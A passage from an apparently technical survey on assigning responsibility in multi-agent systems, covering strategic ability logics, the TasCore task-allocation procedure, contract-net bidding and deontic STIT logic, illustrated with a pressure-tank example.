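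D's doubt has to be about what A knows. If D were unsure only about which valve is blocked, A's strategy of opening the clear one would still succeed in every case D considers possible. The second shell game that Jiang and colleagues use to illustrate the loss of ability seems to fail for this reason. In that game, the guesser who saw the ball also picks the shell and is joined by one who saw nothing. The informed guesser can tell the two positions apart and picks correctly in both, so the pair can still win.

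*A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) also considers a common-knowledge version of ability. The group's strategy must also work in states that one member thinks another might consider possible, and so on along any chain of members, which makes it even harder for a large group to qualify. Such definitions are useful if every member must be certain of success before the group will start. They are too strict for finding out who can stop the tank from bursting, because D's doubts do not affect the valve.

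### From past harms to present ability

Baier and colleagues also connect the ability to prevent a harm with responsibility for it afterwards. They call a group "strategically backward responsible" for a harm if, at some point before it occurred, the group had a strategy that it knew would prevent the harm, and no smaller part of the group had such a strategy.

In one example, three people injured in a car accident each need immediate help from a different person. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can help one victim. Any three bystanders form a minimal able group. Suppose the first and third help but the second and fourth do not, so one victim dies. Only the fourth is strategically backward responsible, because the fourth knew that one victim still needed help and that nobody else was coming. The second could have hoped that the later arrivals would help the remaining victims.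 The fourth bystander alone could not have guaranteed at the outset that all three victims would live, so an agent can be backward responsible for a harm without having been able to prevent it alone from the start.

The theorem therefore considers every way in which the harm could happen. It states that a group is forward responsible if and only if two conditions hold:

1. For every possible course of events that ends in the harm, the group contains a strategically backward responsible group.
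2. No smaller part of the group meets the first condition.

A group able to prevent a harm can fail to do so only by missing a chance that it, or some part of it, knew it had. Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove the narrower result that a group is backward responsible for a particular history if and only if it was forward responsible in some state along that history.

One direction of the theorem is easy, because a group with a strategy that works from the start always had at least that chance to prevent the harm. The other direction requires combining many separate chances into one strategy. For each course of events that ends in the harm, the combined strategy follows a preventing strategy from the first information set at which the group knows how to prevent the harm. Perfect recall, which means that a player never forgets what it has observed or done, ensures that these preventing strategies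 never conflict, because no course of events can then pass through two of these sets.

Baier and colleagues treat the group as one player, which also needs perfect recall, so their theorem requires members to pool their knowledge. Suppose that B cannot signal and A knows only what it sees for itself. Whenever the tank bursts, B had seen which valve was blocked, and at that moment A and B had a strategy that would have worked, which was for A to open the other valve. So in every possible burst, the pair had missed a chance to prevent it. But the pair had no strategy for preventing a burst from the start, because A could not tell which valve was blocked. Baier and colleagues give a counterexample of the same form. If A and B pool their knowledge, A knows which valve is blocked and the theorem holds again.

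A designer can use the theorem to learn from real or simulated accidents. A single burst in which A and B never had a chance to prevent it that they knew about would prove that they are not an able group. To prove that they are able, the designer would have to examine every possible burst.

### How much computation it takes

Baier and colleagues prove that a computer can check in polynomial time whether a given group is forward responsible. The computing time therefore grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Their method treats the group and everyone else as opponents in a two-player game, in which the group scores 1 if the harm doesn't happen. The group can prevent the harm if it can secure an expected score of 1, which known algorithms can determine quickly. To check that the group is minimal, the computer repeats the test with each member removed in turn. Removing one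 member at a time is enough because a group that pools its knowledge can do anything that a smaller part of it can.

The input here is the whole game tree, which lists every possible course of events. If a system offers one choice between two options at each step, its tree has more than a billion paths after 30 steps. A concurrent game structure can be much smaller because different histories can lead to the same state. But the problem becomes harder with individual knowledge and memoryless strategies, where checking ATL formulas on models that list every state is complete for the class Δ₂ᴾ. Problems in this class can be solved in polynomial time by a program that can call a solver for NP problems, for which nobody knows a generally fast method.

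Engineers usually describe a system compactly, with variables and rules, rather than listing every state. Thirty on-off variables can produce more than a billion states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking ATL with uniform memoryless strategies is P^NEXP-complete when the input is a compact description, correcting an earlier result that had placed it in a different class. P^NEXP is like Δ₂ᴾ, except that the solver has to handle problems in which even checking a proposed answer may take exponential time. When agents have full information, checking ATL takes polynomial time on a complete list of states, but it is still EXP-complete on a compact description, so no method can be fast in every case.

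These results apply to testing one formula or one group. A designer who wants to find every minimal group able to prevent the harm may have to test many groups. Three agents form seven groups, but twenty form more than a million. An exact search is therefore realistic for a small team with a simplified model of its surroundings. For a large team, the designer would usually have to propose a few groups and test only those.

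### Why a proof of ability does not assign the duty

This kind of calculation is most useful for showing that a planned assignment cannot work. If the designer plans to have A alone ensure that the tank survives, the calculation shows before anything is built that A cannot guarantee it. If even all the agents together cannot guarantee prevention, no assignment of duties can, and the designer has to add a sensor, a valve or more time. An agent that cannot rule out the harm may still be able to make it less likely, and work on responsibility anticipation addresses this case.

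The proof that A and C can save the tank is worth little if either valve might jam when an agent tries to open it and the model leaves this out. The test is also strict, because it treats everyone outside the group as a possible opponent. A fails partly because B might lie. If B's program reliably sends true signals, A may need no other help, but the basic ATL test doesn't take B's reliability into account.

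The logic also doesn't determine which able group should act. At the tank it finds three pairs, and if the designer tells all three agents only that some pair must act, each agent can leave the work to the other two. Baier and colleagues calculate each agent's share of responsibility from how often its arrival makes a group able to prevent the harm when agents join one at a time in every possible order. At the tank, the second agent to join always makes the group able, so each agent's share is one third. Equal shares give the designer no reason to prefer one pair to another. Choosing a pair requires another procedure, such as TasCore, which gives each task to a group that can fulfil it.

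Even after the designer has chosen a pair, its members need to follow the same plan. A and C have two simple ways to save the tank without B. A can open the left valve and C the right, or A can open the right and C the left. If A follows the first plan and C the second, both open the left valve, and the tank bursts if that is the blocked one. The formula ⟨⟨{A, C}⟩⟩□¬burst is true in the start state because at least one winning plan exists. It is true even if A and C have never agreed on a plan, or if neither ever opens a valve.

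## How can a procedure give each task to a group that can fulfil it?

Even with a list of able groups, the designer must still choose which group should act, and several hazards may need the same agents. *Multiagent Task Coordination as Task Allocation Plus Task Responsibility* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2020) describes TasCore, a procedure that turns a goal for the whole team into tasks for particular groups. A second part of TasCore assigns responsibility afterwards for tasks left undone. Yazdanpanah and colleagues consider this justified only if the group could have done the task. In their example of a family picnic, the parents could not reasonably blame a daughter without a driving licence for failing to drive.

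### From a goal to an allocation

Suppose B, the agent with the sensor at the pressure tank, has a second job. It can sound an alarm that clears staff from the building, but it can send only one message per step, either the alarm or a signal to A and C. The designer wants the tank not to burst and the alarm to go out in the first step. TasCore would handle this as follows:

1. Split the goal into tasks and write each as a temporal formula. Here the tasks are □¬burst ("the tank never bursts") and ○alarm, where ○ means "in the next state".
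2. Check that the goal is suitable, which means that all the agents together have a uniform strategy for achieving every task. They do, because A and C can open one valve each while B sounds the alarm.
3. Use a model checker to find every minimal able group for each task. For the tank, these are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. For the alarm, the only one is {B}.
4. Choose one group per task and check any groups that share members. If two groups share a member, they must together form a minimal group able to ensure both tasks. {A, B} and {B} fail this check, because B would have to use its first message for the alarm and A would not learn which valve is clear. {B, C} and {B} fail for the same reason.
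5. Allocate the tasks. A and C get the tank, and B gets the alarm.

The fourth step can ignore groups with no members in common. Each group's strategy works whatever everyone else does, so these groups cannot stop each other from fulfilling their tasks.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues call an allocation valid if the goal is achieved whenever all agents fulfil their tasks. An allocation that gave the tank to A and C but the alarm to nobody would be invalid. A valid allocation therefore meets the first of the five conditions, coverage, but only for hazards that the designer included in the goal.

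If the tank were the only task, all three pairs would pass and TasCore would have no rule for choosing between them. *Task Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2020), a shorter paper on the same problem, suggests ranking allocations by cost. *Fair decomposition of group obligations* (Alechina, van der Hoek and Logan) splits a group's duty into individual duties and uses social norms, including fairness constraints, to limit which splits are acceptable.

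### Why tasks need time limits

If the designer had written ◇alarm, meaning "the alarm goes out at some time", the fourth step of the procedure would also have accepted {A, B} for the tank. B could signal to A first and sound the alarm one time step later. B would fulfil its task even if it sounded the alarm the next day. The missing deadline changes which groups count as able, and so affects the allocation before any agent has acted.

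Yazdanpanah and colleagues make the same point about the picnic. If the task is only to have food ready eventually, the parents may give it to someone who can guarantee food next week, although the picnic is this weekend. The paper uses linear temporal logic, which can also require a condition to hold until another becomes true, or to hold permanently. Tasks such as keeping a place tidy need a permanent condition, because tidying once does not fulfil them.

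Longer deadlines are awkward to write this way. For example, "the alarm goes out within three steps" becomes ○alarm ∨ ○○alarm ∨ ○○○alarm, where ∨ means "or". Metric temporal logic attaches the time interval to the operator, so the same task becomes ◇[1,3]alarm. *Capability Augmentation for Heterogeneous Dynamic Teaming with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2024) uses this logic to specify tasks for individual agents.

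### A suitable goal that the procedure cannot allocate

Yazdanpanah and colleagues present a theorem that every suitable goal has an allocation that passes both the test for minimal able groups and the test for shared members. To prove this, they collect the minimal able groups for each task, then state that suitability guarantees at least one acceptable choice among them. If the whole team can achieve all the tasks together, it can achieve each one, so each task does have at least one minimal able group. But it does not follow that at least one choice of these groups passes the test for shared members.

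The following counterexample is not from the paper. Two tanks will each burst at the end of the next step unless relieved. Agent A can open the valve on tank 1, open the valve on tank 2, start a pump that drains both, or do nothing. The pump works only if agent B switches on the power in the same step. B's only other option is to do nothing, and power without the pump has no effect. Both agents know all of this.

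A and B can save both tanks by using the pump, so the goal is suitable. A alone can save either tank by opening its valve, but cannot save both. B alone cannot ensure that either tank is saved, because A might do nothing. {A} is therefore the only minimal able group for each task, so the first test leaves it as the only candidate for both. The second test then requires {A} to be able to ensure both tasks, because they have the same group, and it cannot. TasCore therefore finds no allocation, even though A and B can save both tanks together.

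Applying the second test only when the two groups are different might repair the theorem, but it would contradict another result in the paper, which states that no group receives two tasks it cannot fulfil together. A would receive both tasks and be unable to fulfil them.

The designer can solve the problem by merging the two tasks into one, "neither tank bursts", for which {A, B} is the minimal able group. Merging works for any suitable goal. If necessary, the designer can merge all the tasks and give them to the smallest part of the team that can achieve the whole goal. Such a part must exist, because a suitable goal is one the full team can achieve. However, the tasks are then no longer divided, and a larger group has to coordinate on all of them.

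Another weakness of the test for shared members is that it compares only two tasks at a time. Suppose the pump would drain three tanks and A can open any two valves in the step. A can ensure any pair of tasks, so every comparison succeeds and TasCore gives A all three tasks. But A can save only two tanks, and B has no task. To prevent this, the designer would have to check that a single strategy fulfils all the tasks of groups linked by shared members.

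The suitability test can also reject a goal that some agents could achieve, because it uses subjective ability, which a group can lose when a less informed agent joins. At the original tank without C, for example, A can save the tank alone once B's signal has arrived, but a team that also includes the logging program D fails the test. A designer who relied on this result would abandon a tank that A could save. It would be better to test smaller groups before concluding that a goal is unachievable.

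Yazdanpanah and colleagues say they do not assign the whole goal to the whole team because of this loss of ability. However, that reason does not apply to a goal that has passed their suitability test, because a goal passes only if the whole team has a strategy for achieving it. A better reason for dividing the goal is that fewer agents then have to coordinate on each task.

### Able groups that may not act

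A second theorem states that a TasCore allocation is "stable", meaning that no group has a rational incentive to neglect its tasks. This guarantees compliance, the fourth condition, only if agents in an organisation prefer to do their tasks when they can. The proof assumes this preference and shows only that each group has a strategy for fulfilling its task. The assumption fails in the volunteer's dilemma, where an agent that would lose more than it gained by acting stays idle even when it is assigned the task and able to do it.

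The assumption may be reasonable if one designer programs all the agents and gives them no competing aims, but it is less reasonable if the agents belong to different companies or must save their own resources. Yazdanpanah and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out preferences and incentives. They also point out that an agent might block its own strategies to avoid receiving a task, and suggest rewarding agents for the tasks they fulfil.

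Searching for minimal groups keeps agents free for other work, but it also removes redundancy. If one member of a minimal group fails, the remaining members cannot guarantee the outcome. In their shorter paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues list backup groups as a desirable addition for uncertain environments.

As a limited remedy, the designer can run TasCore again from the current state and give unfinished tasks to different groups. Yazdanpanah and colleagues claim that this always produces an allocation if the goal is suitable in every state, but this claim has the same gap as their existence theorem. For many hazards, the goal is also not suitable in every state. If A and C both open the blocked valve in the first step, no group can then save the tank.

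TasCore also does not specify what each member of the chosen group should do. Yazdanpanah and colleagues regard the agents as autonomous, so they leave the members to agree on a joint strategy themselves.

### What the allocator must know and compute

TasCore assumes that the allocator has perfect information about the agents, including their abilities and knowledge, although the agents themselves may have incomplete information. In the tank example, the allocator must know that B's sensor works, that B's signals reach A and C, and that A and C each have one opening left. If someone disconnects the sensor and nobody updates the model, TasCore may assign the tank to A and B, who cannot guarantee that it survives.

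The model checker must also find strategies, which can be slow. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga's *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* describes a method for checking whether a single group can fulfil a task. The method guesses a uniform strategy, deletes every transition the strategy rules out, and checks whether the task is fulfilled on every remaining path. The last two steps are fast for simple tasks, but guessing the right strategy is difficult because there can be so many. An agent with three actions in each of 20 situations it can tell apart has about 3.5 billion memoryless strategies.

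The form of the tasks affects the cost as well. The proof of the existence theorem relies on model checking for ATL, which allows only one temporal operator after ⟨⟨G⟩⟩. But the suitability test and the test for shared members both combine several temporal conditions, and a deadline such as ○○ needs two operators in a row. Bulling and colleagues give the following results for uniform memoryless strategies, measured against the length of the formula and the number of transitions in the model:

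| What a group must ensure | Example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One simple temporal condition | ⟨⟨{B}⟩⟩○alarm | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| A combination of simple conditions | ⟨⟨{A, B, C}⟩⟩(□¬burst ∧ ○alarm) | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |
| Any formula of linear temporal logic | ⟨⟨{A, B}⟩⟩○○open | PSPACE-complete |

The symbol ∧ means "and". Δ₃ᴾ is one level above Δ₂ᴾ in a hierarchy of increasingly hard problems. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, even if the time needed grows exponentially. These are worst-case results for whole classes of formulas, so a particular small system may be quick to check.

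The model grows quickly with the size of the team. If each of k agents has d actions in each of n states, the model can have up to n × dᵏ transitions. Eight agents with three actions each have 6,561 joint actions in a single state. There may also be many groups to test. Because an extra member can remove an ability, the checker cannot prove that a group is minimal by removing one agent at a time and has to test every smaller subgroup. It must then look for a compatible choice of one minimal group per task, and ten tasks with three minimal groups each allow 59,049 combinations.

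### Asking for bids instead

A designer without a reliable model can ask the agents what they can do. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) develops a way for networked computers to distribute work by announcing tasks and inviting bids. Its example is a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic across a large area.

A computer with a task to hand out becomes the manager of that task. It announces the task, the requirements for bidders, the information a bid must contain and a deadline for bids. Idle computers that meet the requirements can bid by describing their relevant capabilities. The manager awards the contract to the bidder it rates most suitable, and that contractor carries out the task and reports back. The contractor can also subcontract parts of the work. If the contractor fails, the manager can detect this and announce the task again.

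If the manager receives no bids, it can ask the other agents to reply immediately, stating whether they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks. It can then wait and repeat the announcement if they are busy, or loosen the requirements if they are ineligible. It can also do the task itself.

This method uses information that TasCore takes for granted, such as whether an agent is free. But it finds an agent willing to take the task without proving that the agent can fulfil it. At the tank, A could win the contract by truthfully bidding that it can open either valve, although it doesn't know which one is blocked. It could subcontract that question to B, but only if it recognised the problem and had time for another round of bidding.

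A computer that wins a contract may not act on it promptly either. In Smith's version, bids are binding and a computer can win several contracts. It handles them in the order received, so an urgent task may wait behind a trivial one. Smith recognised this danger and was exploring rules that would let urgent tasks interrupt others.

Bidding is harder to rely on with language-model agents because their skills are difficult to specify and their results vary. According to *COALESCE* (2025), this could complicate both choosing between bids and fulfilling contracts when the contract net is applied to such agents. *MarketBench* (2026) analyses an arrangement that pays an agent only if it succeeds. If doing the task costs c and the agent succeeds with probability π, it breaks even with a bid of c/π. An agent with a cost of 2 bids 4 if it expects to succeed half the time, and 2.50 if it expects to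 succeed 80% of the time. If it knows it cannot succeed, no finite payment is enough. Low bids therefore indicate ability only if agents estimate their own chances accurately. An agent that overestimates its chances bids too low and may win a task that it is likely to fail.

*EAIR* (2026) tests this kind of self-assessment with language-model agents that bid to review a contract containing three defects. Only an agent that can consult the company's legal policy can see the most important defect. Across 240 bidding episodes, the experiment compares each agent's rating of itself with its score when it reviews the contract alone, and separately records whether the task goes to the agent with the policy. In a comparison of 30 episodes, a generalist agent's wording was more assertive under competition in 12 and less assertive in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *EAIR* argues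 from these comparisons that tasks should be assigned by independently assessed expertise.

To give a task to a group that can fulfil it, the assigning agent has to know which claims about capabilities someone has verified. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) finds that existing protocols for language-model agents do not adequately separate the capabilities agents report about themselves from those someone else has attested. The paper also proposes delegation contracts with limits such as deadlines and budgets. Adding a contract made a task message 54% longer, but the extra 525 bytes are negligible compared with the text language models usually process.

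A designer with at least a simple model of the system can combine bidding with model checking. The bids would show which agents are free and willing, and the model checker would test only groups of those agents. Five bidders form only 31 groups. If none of these groups can guarantee prevention, the designer can use the remaining time to approach agents that did not bid.

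## What does an obligation to ensure an outcome require?

An agent assigned a task, whether by model checking or by bidding, has a duty to bring about some outcome. STIT, short for "sees to it that", is a family of logics for stating what such a duty requires. It describes what an agent's actual choice guarantees, whereas strategic logic describes what a group could achieve with a suitable strategy. Deontic versions of STIT, which can express duties, also describe what the agent ought to choose.

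### Choices as sets of histories

A STIT model is a tree of moments that branches towards the future, because more than one thing may happen next. A history is one complete path through the tree. Several histories usually pass through a moment, and they are the courses of events still possible at that point.

A choice is a set of these histories. If A opens the left valve, it rules out every history in which it does something else at that moment, and its choice is the set that remains. The remaining histories still differ because Nature and the other agents are also choosing. An agent's available choices never overlap, and together they cover every history that passes through the moment.

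STIT models also assume independence of agents, which means that any combination of available choices, one from each agent, must have at least one history in common. No agent can therefore remove another's options at the same moment. This restricts how a modeller can describe options. If A and C share one key, "take the key" can't be an option for both, because no history contains both of them taking it. The modeller has to write "reach for the key" instead and let something else determine who gets it.

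At a moment in a history, agent i sees to it that p if p holds in every history that belongs to the choice i makes there. Suppose A opens the right valve at the same moment as Nature blocks the left one. The tank survives, but A has not seen to it that the tank survives, because A's choice also contains a history in which Nature blocks the right valve and the tank does not survive.

By this definition, an agent also sees to it that two and two make four. The "deliberative" version excludes such cases by requiring that p be false in at least one history through the moment. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) uses this version to express refraining: an agent refrains from bringing about p if it deliberately sees to it that it does not deliberately see to it that p. Refraining is therefore a choice, open only to an agent that could have brought about p.

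### The dominance ought at the tank

The philosopher John Horty's "dominance ought" derives an agent's duties from the choices it has and from a number attached to each history, which measures how good that history is. The derivation has three steps:

1. Compare the agent's choices separately for each combination of choices that the other agents, including Nature, could make. One choice dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some case. If a case leaves several histories open, "at least as good" means that every history under the one choice is at least as good as every history under the other.
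2. Keep the choices that no other choice dominates.
3. The agent ought to see to it that p if every choice that remains guarantees p.

A simpler version of the tank example has one step, no B and no sensor. Nature blocks a valve at the same moment as A acts, and the tank bursts at the end of the step unless the clear valve is open. A history has the value 1 if the tank survives and 0 if it bursts.

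| A's choice | Nature blocks the left valve | Nature blocks the right valve |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Open the left valve | 0 | 1 |
| Open the right valve | 1 | 0 |

Opening either valve dominates doing nothing, but neither valve dominates the other, because each is better in one of the two cases. Both remaining choices guarantee that A opens a valve, so A ought to see to it that it opens a valve. Neither guarantees that the tank survives, so A has no obligation to see to it that the tank survives. Both results stay the same if C can also open a valve in that step. A and C could then save the tank by opening one valve each, but that would be a duty of the pair, and deriving each member's part from it takes further work.

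If a designer recognises only duties to ensure that the harm doesn't happen, A has no duty here and may do nothing. Without C, the tank then bursts in both cases, although opening either valve would have saved it in one of them. The designer should therefore give A a duty to do something it can guarantee, such as opening a valve, but should not count the tank as protected just because A can fulfil that duty.

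A small loss can also remove the duty to open a valve. Suppose opening one uses a little power, which lowers the value of the history by 0.01. If A picks the blocked valve, the result is now slightly worse than if it had done nothing. Opening a valve therefore no longer dominates doing nothing, and A no longer has a duty to open one. Making the burst a thousand times worse wouldn't restore the duty, because under dominance a large gain in one case can't make up for a small loss in another. A designer who uses this definition has to leave such losses out of the values.

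### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

Under the dominance ought, an agent never has a duty that it cannot fulfil. An agent with finitely many choices always has at least one choice that no other choice dominates. If the agent ought to see to it that p, that choice guarantees p, so the agent can fulfil the duty by making it.

This is one version of the principle that "ought implies can". *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2021) distinguishes ten versions found in the philosophical literature. Eight of them require something to be possible, or at least consistent, before an agent can have a duty that p. The last column applies each condition to an order that makes A alone responsible for the survival of the one-step tank.

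| What "can" means | What a duty that p requires | Does A's order meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | The agent has no duty that p be false | Yes, if no other order conflicts |
| Actual possibility | p can still come true | Yes |
| Ability | The agent has a choice that guarantees p | No |
| Violability | p can still fail | Yes |
| Refrainability | The agent can see to it that it does not see to it that p | Yes |
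| Opportunity | p can still come true and can still fail | Yes |
| Ability and opportunity | The agent has a choice that guarantees p, and p can still fail | No |
| Control | The agent has a choice that guarantees p and another that guarantees that p fails | No |

The other two versions require only that p *ought* to be possible, or that the agent *ought* to be able to bring it about. A's order could stand under either version, and A's inability would count as a defect in the situation.

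If an obligation requires only actual possibility, a designer can list A as responsible for the tank, since A might open the clear valve by luck. The roster then looks complete, although A cannot guarantee that the tank survives. Under the ability reading, the same order creates no duty. That reading is more useful for preventing harm because the designer can see that no one is responsible for the tank before it is in danger.

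A duty should not also require control, a condition that van Berkel and Lyon themselves call "perhaps too strong". Suppose everyone can see that the right valve is clear. A and C can each guarantee that the tank survives, but neither can guarantee that it bursts, because the other may open the valve. Neither therefore has control, so if duties required it, neither would have a duty to save the tank. Adding a backup would then cancel the duty of the agent it was meant to support. Requiring only refrainability avoids this problem, because A can still neglect its duty by doing nothing and leaving the outcome to C.

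### What A ought to do and what A can know

In the one-step tank, Nature moves at the same time as A. If Nature has instead already blocked the left valve when A's turn comes, the left valve is blocked in every history through the current moment, so opening the right valve guarantees the tank's survival and dominates A's other choices. By Horty's definition, A ought to open the right valve and ought to see to it that the tank survives, even if A does not know which valve is clear.

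Horty recognised this difficulty and illustrated it with puzzles, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) take up in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. In one, an agent places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from a second agent. The second agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A correct bet wins €10, and a wrong bet or no bet wins nothing. Whichever way the coin lies, the winning bet is the single best choice, so the second agent ought to win. The agent knows this, because it is true in both situations the agent considers possible, but it does not know which bet to make.

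Ramírez Abarca and Broersen respond by separating two kinds of duty. An objective ought depends on the actual situation, whether or not the agent knows what it is, while a subjective ought depends on comparing the agent's choices across all the situations it cannot tell apart. By their definition of the subjective ought, betting on heads and betting on tails are each better than not betting, and neither is better than the other. The agent therefore subjectively ought to bet, but has no subjective duty to win.

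The tank has the same structure, with valves instead of the sides of the coin. Objectively, A ought to save the tank, but subjectively A ought only to open a valve. The one-step version also gave this second answer, because it let Nature move at the same time as A. In another of Horty's puzzles, the agent receives €5 for not betting. Objectively it still ought to bet, because the right bet wins €10, but subjectively it has no duty to bet. The €5 has the same effect as the power saved by leaving the valves shut.

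Their definition must be changed to handle a team, because it compares all the histories under one choice with all the histories under another without holding the other agents' choices fixed. Suppose C can also open a valve. A may do nothing and get a good outcome because C opened the clear valve, or open the blocked valve and get a bad outcome because C did nothing. No choice then dominates doing nothing, so A loses even its subjective duty to open a valve. Comparing A's choices separately for each of C's possible choices, as Horty's definition does, restores the duty.

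Orders to an agent should state subjective duties. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen restrict their models so that an agent always knows its subjective duties and can knowingly fulfil them. An objective duty still helps the designer see what A would have to be told. Once A learns that the left valve is blocked, its subjective duty changes from opening a valve to opening the right-hand one, and it also gains a subjective duty to save the tank.

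### Why "eventually" is not enough

A duty to bring something about at some point in the future is an achievement obligation, a notion that Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, takes from earlier work, including a 2003 paper by Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre. Lorini uses it to define commitments. Agent i is committed to agent j to ensure p if two conditions hold:

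- in every possible history in which i never sees to it that p, now or later, i fails j for good;
- i is not already seeing to it that p.

In Lorini's example, a member of a conference's programme committee agrees to review some articles for the chair. The commitment ends when the reviewer completes the reviews. Lorini proves that until then it persists unless someone cancels it, for instance by giving the reviews to someone else.

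However, nobody can show that this reviewer has broken the commitment while the reviews are still possible. After a thousand days without a review, the reviewer may still write one the next day. Only a whole history without a review is a breach, and nobody can observe a whole history. If A's duty at the tank were only to open the clear valve eventually, a backup told to "step in once A has broken its duty" might wait forever.

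Lorini leaves obligations with deadlines to later work. If a deadline requires A to open the clear valve by the second step, anyone who can observe the valve knows after that step whether A has failed. That is too late for the tank, so a deadline meant to trigger a backup has to fall early enough for the backup to act.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that, under the dominance ought, an agent can lose a duty without having fulfilled it. An agent may have a duty to bring about p eventually, fail to do so now, and no longer have the duty at the next moment, even though it could still bring about p. This can happen because, after the agent has made a poor choice, the best remaining choice may be one that doesn't lead to p.

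Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the duty does carry over if the agent has chosen optimally so far and p could not have come about yet. This result is of limited help because, if the agent's best choice guaranteed that p would happen eventually, p is already certain and nothing the agent does next can breach the duty. A choice guarantees a later outcome only if no later choice, including the agent's own, can prevent it. Waiting in the first step therefore doesn't guarantee that A will open a valve in the second, because A may change its mind. A designer who wants A's duty to survive a missed opportunity has to state the duty for each step or specify that it persists, as Lorini does.

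### Rules for self-driving cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the dominance ought to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of six rules for self-driving cars from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye. The rules are meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised four and left out two as too vague. One of the omitted rules, the closest of the six to a general duty to prevent harm, requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

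The rule against hitting a car from behind can be written in two ways. In the first, the car ought to see to it that there is no such collision. In the second, it ought to see to it that it does not deliberately ensure one. The second is easier to meet because, in uncertain traffic, there may be no single choice that rules out every later collision, but a car can still avoid making one certain.

The easier wording can fail when several agents could prevent the harm. In the one-step tank with both A and C, neither agent makes a burst certain by doing nothing, since the other might open the clear valve. If both do nothing, the tank bursts even though neither agent ensured it. If A were the only agent, doing nothing would make the burst certain, so the same wording would require A to open a valve. A designer who copies such a rule from one machine to a team may remove the duty to act without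 noticing.

The formalisation also exposed a problem in RSS, which makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and others. A car that keeps braking may lead the driver behind to brake too, and a third car may then hit the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing the first car to refrain from refraining from facilitating such an accident. In STIT, refraining from refraining from something is logically equivalent to doing it, so RSS would allow the car to facilitate the accident. The derivation is valid, but it covers fewer cases than the example suggests, because the formula requires the car's choice to guarantee the accident, and a driver who keeps a safe distance can usually still prevent one.

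Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's third contribution is a model checker, which they ran on a highway-driving controller from the literature. It takes a description of the controller's states, actions and transition values, finds the best first actions, and checks whether all of them guarantee a given outcome. If they do, the controller has a duty to ensure that outcome. The checker verifies that the controller has this duty, which they stress is different from verifying that the controller meets it.

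The checker's test for the best actions is cruder than Horty's definition. It finds the lowest and highest value that each action can lead to, and discards an action only if another action's lowest value is above its highest. In the one-step tank without C, doing nothing always leads to 0 and opening a valve leads to 0 or 1, so the checker would count doing nothing among the best actions and wrongly report that A has no duty to open a valve. Horty's definition also rules out every action that the checker discards, so a designer can trust any duty the checker finds, though it may miss others.

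### Obligations that are true and unmet

An agent can have an obligation and not fulfil it. Whether A ought to open a valve depends on the choices available to A and on the values of the histories, not on which choice A makes. If A does nothing, "A ought to see to it that it opens a valve" is true and "A opens a valve" is false, at the same moment in the same history. Whatever is necessary is also true, so logicians cannot treat "obligatory" as a kind of "necessary".

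A designer can also use a logic of duties to derive what an agent ought to do after it breaches a duty. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) describes a car behind a slower one on a road with oncoming traffic. The car ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out anyway, it ought to be back in its lane within two time steps. This new duty follows from the values of the histories that are still possible, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for it.

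*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) provides a procedure for checking compliance. Given a list of facts and duties, it can determine whether an agent has a particular duty, whether a choice the agent is considering would comply, and whether the agent can fulfil all its duties together. The last check would detect the conflict if a designer required B both to signal to A and to sound the alarm in a step when B can send only one message. The procedure returns either a proof or a counterexample, so a person can inspect the reasons for each answer.

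These checks may take too long for an agent that has to act within one step. Lyon and van Berkel acknowledge that logical methods may be unsuitable for fast decisions. Even without duties, deciding whether a STIT formula about several agents can be true is NEXPTIME-complete, so it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The designer can instead run the checks before the system starts and correct any orders that conflict. The checks will show that A breaches its duty if it leaves both valves shut, but they will not prevent A from doing so.

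## When a group is obliged to act, which member must act?

A group can have a duty that none of its members has alone. In the one-step tank, Nature blocks one of the two valves at the moment the agents choose, so nobody can see which valve is clear. Agents A and C can each open the left valve, open the right valve or do nothing. The results are:

| | C does nothing | C opens left | C opens right |
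|---|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | Tank bursts | Survives only if the right valve is blocked | Survives only if the left valve is blocked |
| A opens left | Survives only if the right valve is blocked | Survives only if the right valve is blocked | Survives |
| A opens right | Survives only if the left valve is blocked | Survives | Survives only if the left valve is blocked |

The dominance ought also applies to groups if one treats each combination of the members' actions as a single choice. Only two joint choices are undominated, the one where A opens the left valve and C opens the right, and the one where they do the reverse. Both guarantee that the tank survives, so the pair ought to see to it that the tank survives. But each agent's own duty is only to open a valve. If both open the left valve and Nature has blocked it, the tank bursts even though each has met its duty.

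If A and C each pick a valve at random, this happens a quarter of the time. Two copies of a program that always starts with the left valve would do worse, because both would open the same valve every time and the second would add nothing.

### Why the group's duty does not divide itself

In *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) use models of this kind to argue that a statement about a group's obligation is not equivalent to any list of statements about its members' individual obligations. They assume, for the sake of argument, that a group is just a set of individuals and that its action is just the combination of their actions, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the group being a further entity with a mind of its own.

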